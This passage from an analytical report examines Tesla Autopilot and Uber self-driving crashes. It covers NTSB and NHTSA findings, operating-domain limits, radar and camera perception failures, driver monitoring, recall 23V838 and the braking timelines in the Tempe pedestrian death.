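Nothing enforced the limit on road type at either crash site. The NTSB distinguished *hard constraints*, which the software imposed, from *soft constraints*, which Tesla only wrote down. Hard constraints included a fastened seat belt, detectable lane markings, and a 45 miles per hour cruising limit where the system could not determine the speed limit. Road type was a soft constraint, although the car already determined it from GPS, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs. Tesla used this information to set speed limits and, after Williston, to time its warnings. It could also have used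 it to block activation on unsuitable roads, without adding a sensor.

### Who has to keep a Level 2 car inside its domain

NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007 on June 28, 2016, covering 43,781 cars, and closed it on January 19, 2017, without identifying a defect. It reasoned that the braking system had performed as designed, that crossing collisions were outside what the industry expected of such systems, and that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The closing document lists design factors for Level 2 systems, including whether to restrict a system on roads outside its intended use. It also states three times that Autopilot did not prevent use on any type of road, but NHTSA did not pursue the point.

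In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other automakers limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA develop a way to verify that the automakers had done so. Tesla disagreed. According to the board's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the company believed that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

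The board correctly replied that a Level 2 system has a limited domain under SAE International's standard, which contradicts Tesla's claim that there are no limits. But under the same standard, a Level 2 feature is not expected to monitor its own limits. This supports part of Tesla's position and leaves open its claim that the driver must observe them. The NTSB wanted a safety rule that went beyond the standard's definitions, for practical reasons. Hart observed that few owners read the manual and that some who do will test how far the system can go.

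NHTSA sided with Tesla on who should enforce the operating domain. In June 2020 it wrote to the board that the proposed verification method was "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" (NHTSA, 2020). It noted that there are many declared conditions to check and that Level 2 systems differ widely and change with software updates. US law also requires federal safety standards to be objective and practicable, and a car that works only on mapped roads would be hard to test on an unmapped closed track. The agency asked the board to close the recommendation.

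These are real obstacles to the single method for every condition that the board had asked for. They matter much less for a rule on road type alone, which was the deciding condition in both Florida crashes. Road type changes slowly and is marked on maps, and a tester can check the rule by trying to activate the system on the wrong type of road.

The board kept the recommendation open and rated the response unacceptable. In its 2021 letter, the NTSB also said PE16-007 had not thoroughly examined how drivers misuse Autopilot or what happens when they keep using it outside its domain. By October 2021, Tesla had not responded to the recommendations addressed to it, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

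NHTSA still makes drivers responsible for choosing the operating domain, but it no longer assumes that they know this. After a later inquiry, which led to Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot, the agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. When it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2024, it noted that drivers may be unaware of their responsibility for choosing the domain.

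### The Benavides verdict

A jury considered how to divide responsibility for a third Florida crash, which happened eight weeks after the one in Delray Beach. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

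In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside, as *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) reported. Tesla has settled several other cases before they reached a jury.

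Tesla's appeal was pending in July 2026. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, three times the compensation. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's statutory limit.

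The Key Largo crash also happened outside Autopilot's intended domain, because a road with a stop sign is not a limited-access highway. However, the crash is weak evidence about perception. Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, and if he was, the car might not have braked whatever its sensors detected. The verdict is more relevant to the dispute over responsibility. Although McGee had taken his eyes off the road, the jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, which had let Autopilot run there.

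### What a limit on road type would have changed

If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, it would have reduced *p*, how often the system meets a crossing trailer, almost to zero without changing *e*, the probability that the software misperceives such a trailer.

Lowering *p* helps considerably. After Williston, Tesla changed how Autopilot monitors drivers. From September 2016 the first warning came sooner, and a driver who triggered three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. These measures work over minutes, so they could not have helped at Delray Beach, where the driver's hands were off the wheel for less than eight seconds. Tesla told the board that this was too short to trigger a warning. A block on activation would have taken effect 12 seconds before the crash. Nobody can know whether the driver would then have seen the lorry, but he would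 have been steering the car himself.

Restricting Autopilot to the roads it was designed for would not have removed the weakness from the car. Tesla's emergency braking runs whether or not Autopilot is on, so a person driving the same Model S by hand on US-27A had the same unreliable protection against a crossing lorry. A lorry can also jackknife or overturn across the lanes of a motorway that meets every declared condition, and the car then encounters much the same shape at the same speed. That would be a known limitation inside the domain, on the kind of road where the driver has most reason to trust the system.

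There is only a little evidence that enforcing limits on where Autopilot operates would reduce the pressure to improve it by keeping the fleet away from the problem. Tesla did not enforce the limits, its cars kept meeting cross traffic, and 34 months after the Williston crash a newer car with better sensors failed in nearly the same way. Test requirements might have been a stronger incentive, but NHTSA's consumer ratings tested forward collision warning only against vehicles ahead in the same lane. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to add cross-traffic vehicle profiles to those tests. NHTSA replied that it had already published draft research procedures for crossing and turning traffic and might consider adding them once the research was complete.

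## Stopped emergency vehicles: obstacles that driver assistance filters out or misses

Tesla's manuals ruled out using Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, so crossing trailers were mostly a problem outside its intended domain. Stopped vehicles also block lanes on motorways, where Tesla did intend Autopilot to be used. Since January 2018, Teslas using driver assistance have repeatedly hit fire engines, police cars and road-maintenance lorries stopped on American motorways, often at night and with warning lights flashing.

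### Why radar software discounts stationary objects

As in the crossing crashes, the radar measurement that matters is the closing speed. The software subtracts it from the car's own speed to work out how fast an object is moving over the ground. For a car travelling at 65 miles per hour behind a lorry doing 55, the result is 55, which identifies the lorry as moving traffic. For a parked fire engine the result is zero, as it is for every sign, gantry, guardrail and bridge in view.

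Closing speed barely helps a radar tell a gantry from a fire engine stopped in the lane, because a gantry 100 metres ahead and 6 metres above the road closes only about 0.05 metres per second more slowly. Direction would separate them if the radar measured it finely enough. But if a radar can distinguish directions only to within about four degrees, its uncertainty at 100 metres is 7 metres wide, or roughly two lanes, and a sign on the verge can look the same as a fire engine in the lane.

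Harmless stationary objects far outnumber real obstacles. Suppose a car passes five fixed objects per mile that might be in its lane, and finds its lane blocked once in 10,000 miles. The software then has to dismiss 50,000 harmless objects for every real obstacle. If it wrongly brakes for one in a thousand of them, it makes 50 false stops for each necessary one. Designers of radar-based systems have therefore commonly given stationary objects little weight unless a camera confirmed them or the radar had already tracked them while they were moving.

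Drivers do complain about false braking. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected deceleration in Teslas, which eventually covered 695,000 cars. It closed the case on July 2, 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure suggests that Tesla could have accepted somewhat more false alarms in return for fewer missed obstacles. It does not show how many more, because NHTSA was judging the false braking that drivers experienced with the filtering in place.

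### What the camera must recognise, and when

If the radar return is ambiguous, detection depends on the camera. As in the Williston crash, Tesla's emergency braking required matching detections from radar and camera, and the company told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. A fire engine parked at an angle shows part of its side and part of its rear, and its outline differs from those of the cars in most training images. At night, flashing lights can overexpose parts of the image and leave the bodywork dark. Cones, flares and people on foot add clutter and can hide the vehicle's lower edge, which camera software often uses to estimate distance.

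The camera may also have very little time to detect an obstacle. A tall vehicle ahead hides whatever is in front of it, and if it changes lane, the obstacle appears all at once. Engineers call this a *cut-out*. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, included cut-outs, which it described as challenging, when it assessed the adaptive cruise control of ten car models in 2018. Several models also performed inadequately when they approached a stationary vehicle in plain view.

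A driver travelling at a steady 65 miles per hour needs a warning about 104 metres before a stopped vehicle to avoid hitting it, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. The car travels 44 metres before the driver brakes and another 60 while stopping.

| Time before impact at 65 mph | Distance from the obstacle | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
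| 8 s | 232 m | An attentive driver can stop with about 130 m to spare |
| 3.6 s | 104 m | Last moment for a driver who needs 1.5 s to react |
| 2.1 s | 60 m | Last moment for immediate automatic braking |
| 1 s | 29 m | Immediate automatic braking cuts the impact speed to 47 mph |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | Immediate automatic braking cuts it to 57 mph |

A warning in the last second before impact comes too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. A cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, can leave the driver no spare time even before a warning sounds. If a car follows two seconds behind another vehicle, and the lead vehicle swerves 1.5 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, the following driver has 3.5 seconds. Even a driver looking straight ahead could then barely stop, though there might be time to steer around the obstacle.

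### Culver City, January 22, 2018

The first crash in NHTSA's later series was a cut-out at much lower speed. At 8:40 on a Monday morning, a 2014 Model S was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with Autopilot on. Emergency services had responded 25 minutes earlier to a collision on the other side of the motorway. A police car was on the left shoulder and a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane, both with their emergency lights on.

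The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The Model S was following a large SUV or pickup at 21 miles per hour. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle moved right to go around a stopped fire engine. The cruise control no longer detected anything to follow, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 80 miles per hour. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. It hit the fire engine at 31 miles per hour. The emergency braking never activated, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The fire engine was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

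The car covered about 35 metres in its last three seconds. At 21 miles per hour, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would have needed about 20 metres to stop. When the warning came, the car was less than 7 metres from the fire engine and needed about 12 metres to stop. The acceleration also more than doubled the energy of the impact.

The driver, who had owned the car for about six months and had not read the manual, said he never saw the engine. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or another device. Phone records rule out calls and texts in the minutes before the crash but not other uses. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. In the final 3 minutes 41 seconds it detected no hands on the wheel but gave no alert. At speeds between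 8 and 25 miles per hour, the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel, a limit Tesla later cut to two minutes.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance, an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance. It did not establish why detection came so late. Tesla gave investigators data downloaded from the car, but no camera data was available, so they could not check how the vision software had classified the engine. Filtering of stationary radar returns could explain the late detection, but a slow camera classification would produce the same record.

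### Mountain View, March 23, 2018

Two months later a Model X on Autopilot hit a concrete median barrier on US-101 in Mountain View, California, at about 71 miles per hour, and its driver died. According to the NTSB, Autopilot steered the car out of a lane next to a left-hand exit and into the paved wedge between the main road and the exit ramp. There was no longer a vehicle ahead to follow, so the cruise control accelerated towards its set speed, as it had in Culver City.

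A crash attenuator, a metal structure that crumples to absorb an impact, should have protected the end of the barrier, but another car had wrecked it 11 days earlier and the highway authorities had not repaired it. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect an attenuator, and the systems did not warn the driver or brake. The driver did not brake or steer away either, and the board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The failure began with lane-keeping, since the car would have passed the barrier if it had held its lane. The collision-avoidance systems were the last automatic protection, and they could not respond to a fixed object.

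### How NHTSA built its crash series

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE21-020 on August 13, 2021, after finding eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, and the scenes included emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and road cones. The evaluation covered an estimated 765,000 cars.

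On June 8, 2022, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered 830,000 cars. By then it had added six crashes, drawn from Tesla's answers to its questions, mandatory crash reports and new incidents. It removed one, in Laguna Beach, because the struck vehicle had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. This left 16 crashes, including some into lorries carrying crash attenuators to protect road crews.

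All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, which is too late for a driver to take over. NHTSA's reporting rules still cover these crashes because they include systems that were on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

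The warnings and braking show that many of the cars eventually detected the obstacle. At motorway speed, detection in the last second makes a crash less severe but cannot prevent it.

NHTSA selected these cases for their outcome, so they show a pattern but can't be used to calculate a rate. The agency did not count how many emergency scenes Teslas had passed safely, or how often unassisted drivers hit the same kinds of vehicle. The cases show that *e*, the probability of misperceiving such a scene, is above zero, but not how high it is.

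### Inside the domain, and already known

Tesla considered a divided highway such as Interstate 405 an appropriate road for Autopilot, and NHTSA found that all 16 crashes in its series had happened on the type of road Autopilot was intended for. The declared domain did not exclude darkness or the presence of emergency vehicles, so by the second question of the test, the failures happened inside it.

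Tesla's manual warned owners that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 miles per hour when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. That closely describes the Culver City sequence, although the car there was moving much more slowly. The warning is better read as an admission of what the system could not do on the roads it was meant for than as a limit on its domain, as Tesla could argue. Such a limit would fail for the same reason as an exclusion of mid-block pedestrians, because the car could detect that it had reached the limit only by detecting the stopped vehicle.

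That admission largely answers the third question. The limitation behind the crashes was known from the start of the series, so Tesla did not need 16 crashes to learn of it. A developer can also test for it cheaply by parking a lorry across a test track at night with its lights flashing. Some details of individual scenes, such as an unusual arrangement of flares, may have been new to the software, but vehicles stop on motorways every day. By October 2021, NHTSA was asking Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, so the company had already worked on part of the problem.

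NHTSA also reviewed 191 Autopilot crashes of many kinds and set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as other drivers' actions, or inadequate information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the primary factor appeared to be use outside the operating domain, in conditions the manual warned about, such as roads with junctions, rain or ice. In about half, it appeared to be that the driver did not respond adequately.

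### Whether drivers could do their part

On a Level 2 system, the driver is responsible for responding to hazards. By this reasoning, a car that fails to brake for a fire engine has not malfunctioned, and the crash is the fault of a driver who had eight seconds to look up. The NTSB agreed that an attentive driver in Culver City could have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Tesla responded to the board's findings by saying that its monitoring repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility and that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Fortune, 2019).

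Many of the drivers were meeting Tesla's own test of attention, which measures force on the steering wheel and cannot detect where a driver is looking or what they are thinking about. NHTSA had detailed data on eleven of the 16 crashes, and in all eleven the car registered hands on the wheel before impact. Nine of these drivers received no attention alert until the final minute, and four received none during that last use of Autopilot. None of the eleven took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, when it could still have worked.

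Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people supervise automation, told Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over steering, the brain has little left to do. She said you can have your eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". If she is right, even a camera that tracks the driver's gaze would solve only part of the problem.

The largest body of evidence is in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), published when the agency closed its analysis on April 25. Investigators reviewed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because the data was insufficient or another vehicle was at fault. Of the remaining 467, 145 involved a loss of grip on a slippery road, 111 happened after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it, and 211 were frontal crashes into something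 in the car's path. The frontal crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was ten seconds or more in 19 cases, five to ten in 40, two to five in 42 and under two in 8. A driver at 65 miles per hour needs about 3.6 seconds to stop, so even at that speed an attentive driver would have had time to stop in at least 59 of the 109 crashes. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which the agency could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

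These figures cover more than stopped vehicles on motorways. The frontal crashes include one in which a Model Y hit a turning lorry on a Virginia highway with cross traffic, and another in which a Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The figures also come only from crashes, so they leave out drivers who looked up in time and don't show what share of Autopilot users stop paying attention. Some drivers may have seen the obstacle and expected the car to brake, as it had for every slower vehicle on the trip. The records don't distinguish this misplaced trust from distraction, but either one leaves the car without effective supervision.

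The radar explanation also has limits. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA (2026), so its newer cars have no radar returns to filter out. Yet NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports the same crash pattern across all models and hardware versions. The crashes probably continued without radar because a camera still has to recognise the obstacle in time and the driver still has to be watching.

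Comparison with other makers suggests that drivers alone are not to blame. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then its steering assistance switched off. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, which makes it easier to stay involved. The agency also considered whether Tesla learned of more crashes because its cars report them automatically, and concluded that this did not fully explain the difference.

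Those automatic reports are also a weak basis for Tesla's claim that Autopilot is safer. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and its published crash rates typically count the same kind of crash. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

### Recall 23V838 and the open question about its remedy

After a series of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla conceded in the filing that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It said it disagreed with the agency's analysis but would issue a software update, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

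NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes to Autopilot. Drivers could choose to start it with a single pull of the stalk, in which case overriding the steering would also switch off cruise control. Driver monitoring became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and just after a driver engaged Autopilot. Drivers who repeatedly ignored alerts would lose Autopilot for a week. On two models, the alerts became larger and moved higher on the screen.

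All five changes concern the driver. None was meant to make the car detect a stopped fire engine sooner, and none prevents Autopilot from running on unsuitable roads. The changes follow from NHTSA's definition of the defect as a lack of driver engagement, and they leave the perception failure uncorrected. Supervising the driver better is still a safeguard, because in most of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could time, an attentive person would have had several seconds to react.

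NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on the day it closed its analysis, to examine whether the remedy worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five an accidental override. The crashes occurred over about four months, but it is impossible to tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing the miles driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

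Other concerns did not depend on crash counts. When testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference in warning timing between updated and older cars. On cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off by default, and a driver could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also released updates for some of the same crash types outside the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why the company had not included them in it.

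NHTSA extended the deadline for part of Tesla's answers to September 4, 2024. By January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy, whose adequacy NHTSA had questioned, in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99 percent, according to the agency's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In October 2025 CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, still described Autopilot as under investigation, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a decision on the query since then.

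## The Uber crash in Tempe: changing classifications and a lost tracking history

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman walking a bicycle across the road. In the Tesla crashes, the software missed the obstacle or recognised it too late, whereas Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept tracking her. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions.

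Uber was developing a Level 4 system, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). During testing, a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene.

### What the car recorded

The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's sensors, was heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand of two through lanes. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left. To reach the car's lane, she had to walk past the beginnings of two left-turn lanes and then across the left through lane.

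NTSB investigators built a timeline from sensor data that Uber played back at their request. The NTSB gives the car's distance at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, and the other distances below are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact point | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
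| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

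Accounts differ on the software's first label for the pedestrian. The text of the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives it as "other", and Fortune (2018) reported the same label from the board's preliminary findings. The tables in both the *Vehicle Automation Report* and the NTSB's final report list "vehicle", from the radar, and the final report's text agrees. The *Vehicle Automation Report*'s text may start from the first lidar label, which came 0.4 seconds after the radar's. The software never labeled her a pedestrian.

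Herzberg moved steadily. She entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact and reached the edge of the car's lane about 2.4 seconds later. The left through lane is 4.1 metres wide, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres per second. Knowing that speed 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away, would have been enough to predict that she would be in its lane from about 1.5 seconds before it arrived until about 0.9 seconds after.

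### How a new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a goal based on its label, but it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Such an object counted as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. According to the NTSB, the software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path when its label changed, and it gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross from their measured velocity, if they were labelled a pedestrian throughout.

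At 4.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg's label changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no earlier positions to use, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. Three tenths of a second later it had a few new positions and predicted that she would move along the left lane. She had moved only about half a metre sideways in that time, too little to contradict the normal path of a vehicle. Over the next second or so the label changed several more times, and each time the software again had no earlier positions to use. It therefore predicted either that she would stay still in another lane or that she would move along it, and neither would have put her in the car's way.

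The lost tracking history does not fully explain the prediction errors, because a wrong label seems to have done harm even when it was stable. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle. She walked about 1.7 metres towards the car's lane in that time, yet the system still predicted that she would stay in the left lane. The NTSB cautions that the prediction drew on many factors, but the goal assigned to a bicycle seems to have outweighed a second of sideways movement.

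At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label became "other" again, with Herzberg now partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her to the right, which would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved into the space the plan relied on, and the software detected an emergency.

#### Why software ties tracks to labels

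Labels often change while a tracker follows an object. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a tracker that used fixed roadside lidar. The tracker gave 47 of 48 objects the right label for most of their time in view. The exception was a cyclist who rode straight towards the sensor and so had a narrow outline like a pedestrian's. Another object's label changed several times while the software was still estimating its size. The paper suggests using an object's whole history to choose the most probable label. Uber's software did roughly the reverse and used the latest label to determine whether to consider the history.

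It is sensible to link an object's tracking history to its classification, because labels help a tracker decide which new detection belongs to which existing track. *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024) started from a tracker that ignored labels and found that it could confuse objects of different kinds when they were close together. The modified version does not match a detection with a track of a different class, unless the classes are similar, such as bicycles and motorcycles, because detectors sometimes mix those up.

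Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo (2024) explain in *CORT* that matching within each class also saves computing time, because the work of finding the best matches grows with the cube of the number of objects. Matching 60 objects at once takes on the order of 60³ = 216,000 steps, while matching them in three classes of 20 takes on the order of 3 × 20³ = 24,000.

The drawback is that there may be no existing track of the same class for a detection with a new label to join, so the software treats it as a new object. The exception for similar classes would not have helped Herzberg, because it does not pair vehicles with bicycles. Neither NTSB report gives Uber's reason for discarding the history. The company may have thought that positions recorded under an old label could belong to a different object. That concern is reasonable when two objects pass close together, but Herzberg was crossing an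 otherwise open road.

### One second without braking

Besides capping automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, Uber limited *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. At 45 miles per hour the car moves at v = 20.1 metres per second. With a jerk of j = 5, the brakes take t = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit of a = 7. During that time the car covers

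v*t* − *jt*³/6 = 28.2 − 2.3 = 25.9 metres

and slows to v − *jt*²/2 = 15.2 metres per second. Stopping from there takes another 15.2²/2*a* = 16.5 metres, which makes about 42 metres in all. At its original speed, the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds.

| Braking from 45 mph | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits in March 2018 (7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³) | 42 m | 2.1 s |
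| Uber's limits after the crash (7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³) | 32 m | 1.6 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 29 m | 1.4 s |
| 0.92 g at once, which police found the car could average on that road | 22 m | 1.1 s |

When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped within Uber's braking limits with about 8 metres to spare. When it detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds, the car was 22 metres away, less than the distance it would have covered before its brakes reached the permitted maximum. Braking within the limits from that point would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour.

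The software did not do even that. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called *action suppression*. It held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause, like the cap on braking, because of concern about false alarms. If the car could still avoid the collision within the limits when the second ended, it would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the severity of an impact.

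If the obstacle was real, the pause used up distance the car needed to stop. At 45 miles per hour the car travels 20 metres in a second, so if it could not stop within the limits at the start of the pause, it could not do so at the end. The software would then brake hard only if the hazard had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when suppression began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg.

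The car itself could have done much more in that last second. Stopping from 43 miles per hour at 0.92 g takes about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance left at 1.2 seconds before impact. Because brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force, the car would more likely have hit Herzberg at low speed. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, estimated that braking could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 miles per hour and given her a better chance of surviving. He based this on the preliminary finding that the need to brake was clear at 1.3 seconds. The estimate is cautious because braking delays the impact, which gives the car more time to slow down.

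### Every declared condition held

Uber had declared its operating domain before the crash, and the scene met all the conditions. The car was on a mapped urban route, and the highest speed in the NTSB's timeline is 44.8 miles per hour, just under the limit of 45. The road was dry, and there was no rain or snow. The domain included night driving, and street lamps lit the crossing. Under the second question of the test, the failure therefore happened inside the declared domain.

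The declaration included nothing about people on foot, so in the earlier notation, a person walking a bicycle across the middle of a block belongs to *z*, the undeclared attributes. An exclusion for mid-block pedestrians would not have protected the woman who was killed, for the reasons already given.

### Known limitation or novelty

According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This is slightly too strong, since the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it continually labelled a pedestrian. The NTSB also says the software never labelled the victim a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But under the rules it describes, crosswalks affect the goals the software assigns to people, not the labels. Uber clearly had no general provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the question is whether it could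 easily have known that this mattered on Mill Avenue.

Several features of the site hinted that people might cross there. The median beside the crash was 71 feet wide and had an X of red brick across it that looked like a footpath. According to a blogger's *Description and history of the location of the Tempe crash*, the X was meant for moving cars across if one of the two nearby bridges closed. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing and told people to use the crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and the nearest to the south was half a mile away. A city puts up such signs where it expects people to cross. Two of the signs faced the northbound road, and Uber's mapping process recorded signs.

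Three months after the crash, at the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of the road. The count included everyone on that stretch, whether or not they crossed. A musical event was also taking place nearby, so the usual number is smaller, possibly much smaller. The road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years.

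Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so even a much lower figure would matter. If 66 people a day each spent a minute on the stretch, a car arriving at a random moment would find someone there about one time in 22. If the usual number of people were a tenth of that, the fleet would still have passed someone on foot there more than 200 times. Most of those people may have stayed at the edge of the road, but these figures cover only 500 feet of an 11.2-mile route.

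The strongest evidence comes from Uber's own staff. Operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The crash operator and others told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the test cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB's analysis uses "occasionally" instead of "routinely". Uber was therefore training its operators for a situation that it had not fully provided for in its software.

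US pedestrian deaths have risen sharply since 2009, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) notes that practically all of the increase up to 2018 occurred in darkness, mostly on urban arterial roads. Mill Avenue, with a 45-mile-per-hour limit and 16,800 northbound vehicles a day, is close to the typical setting. In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that over 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, and that the crash was not an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable".

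The situation was arguably novel, but only in how the software had to label it. A person in a dark coat with a bicycle alongside has an outline that combines two of the software's classes. Uber's training data may have contained few such examples, though the NTSB's reports do not cover this. Such gaps are hard for a developer to see in advance.

Engineers, however, had written the rules for handling a poor label, and those rules applied to every object on every drive. Any log of an object whose label changed would have shown the predicted path resetting. The rule that treated "other" objects as stationary also determined how the car responded to unfamiliar objects in general, so a runaway shopping trolley or a loose horse could have caused the same failure. Uber could have found the problem by having someone push a bicycle across a test track, so it was a known limitation under the third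 question of the test.

### The operator, the Volvo brakes and the company

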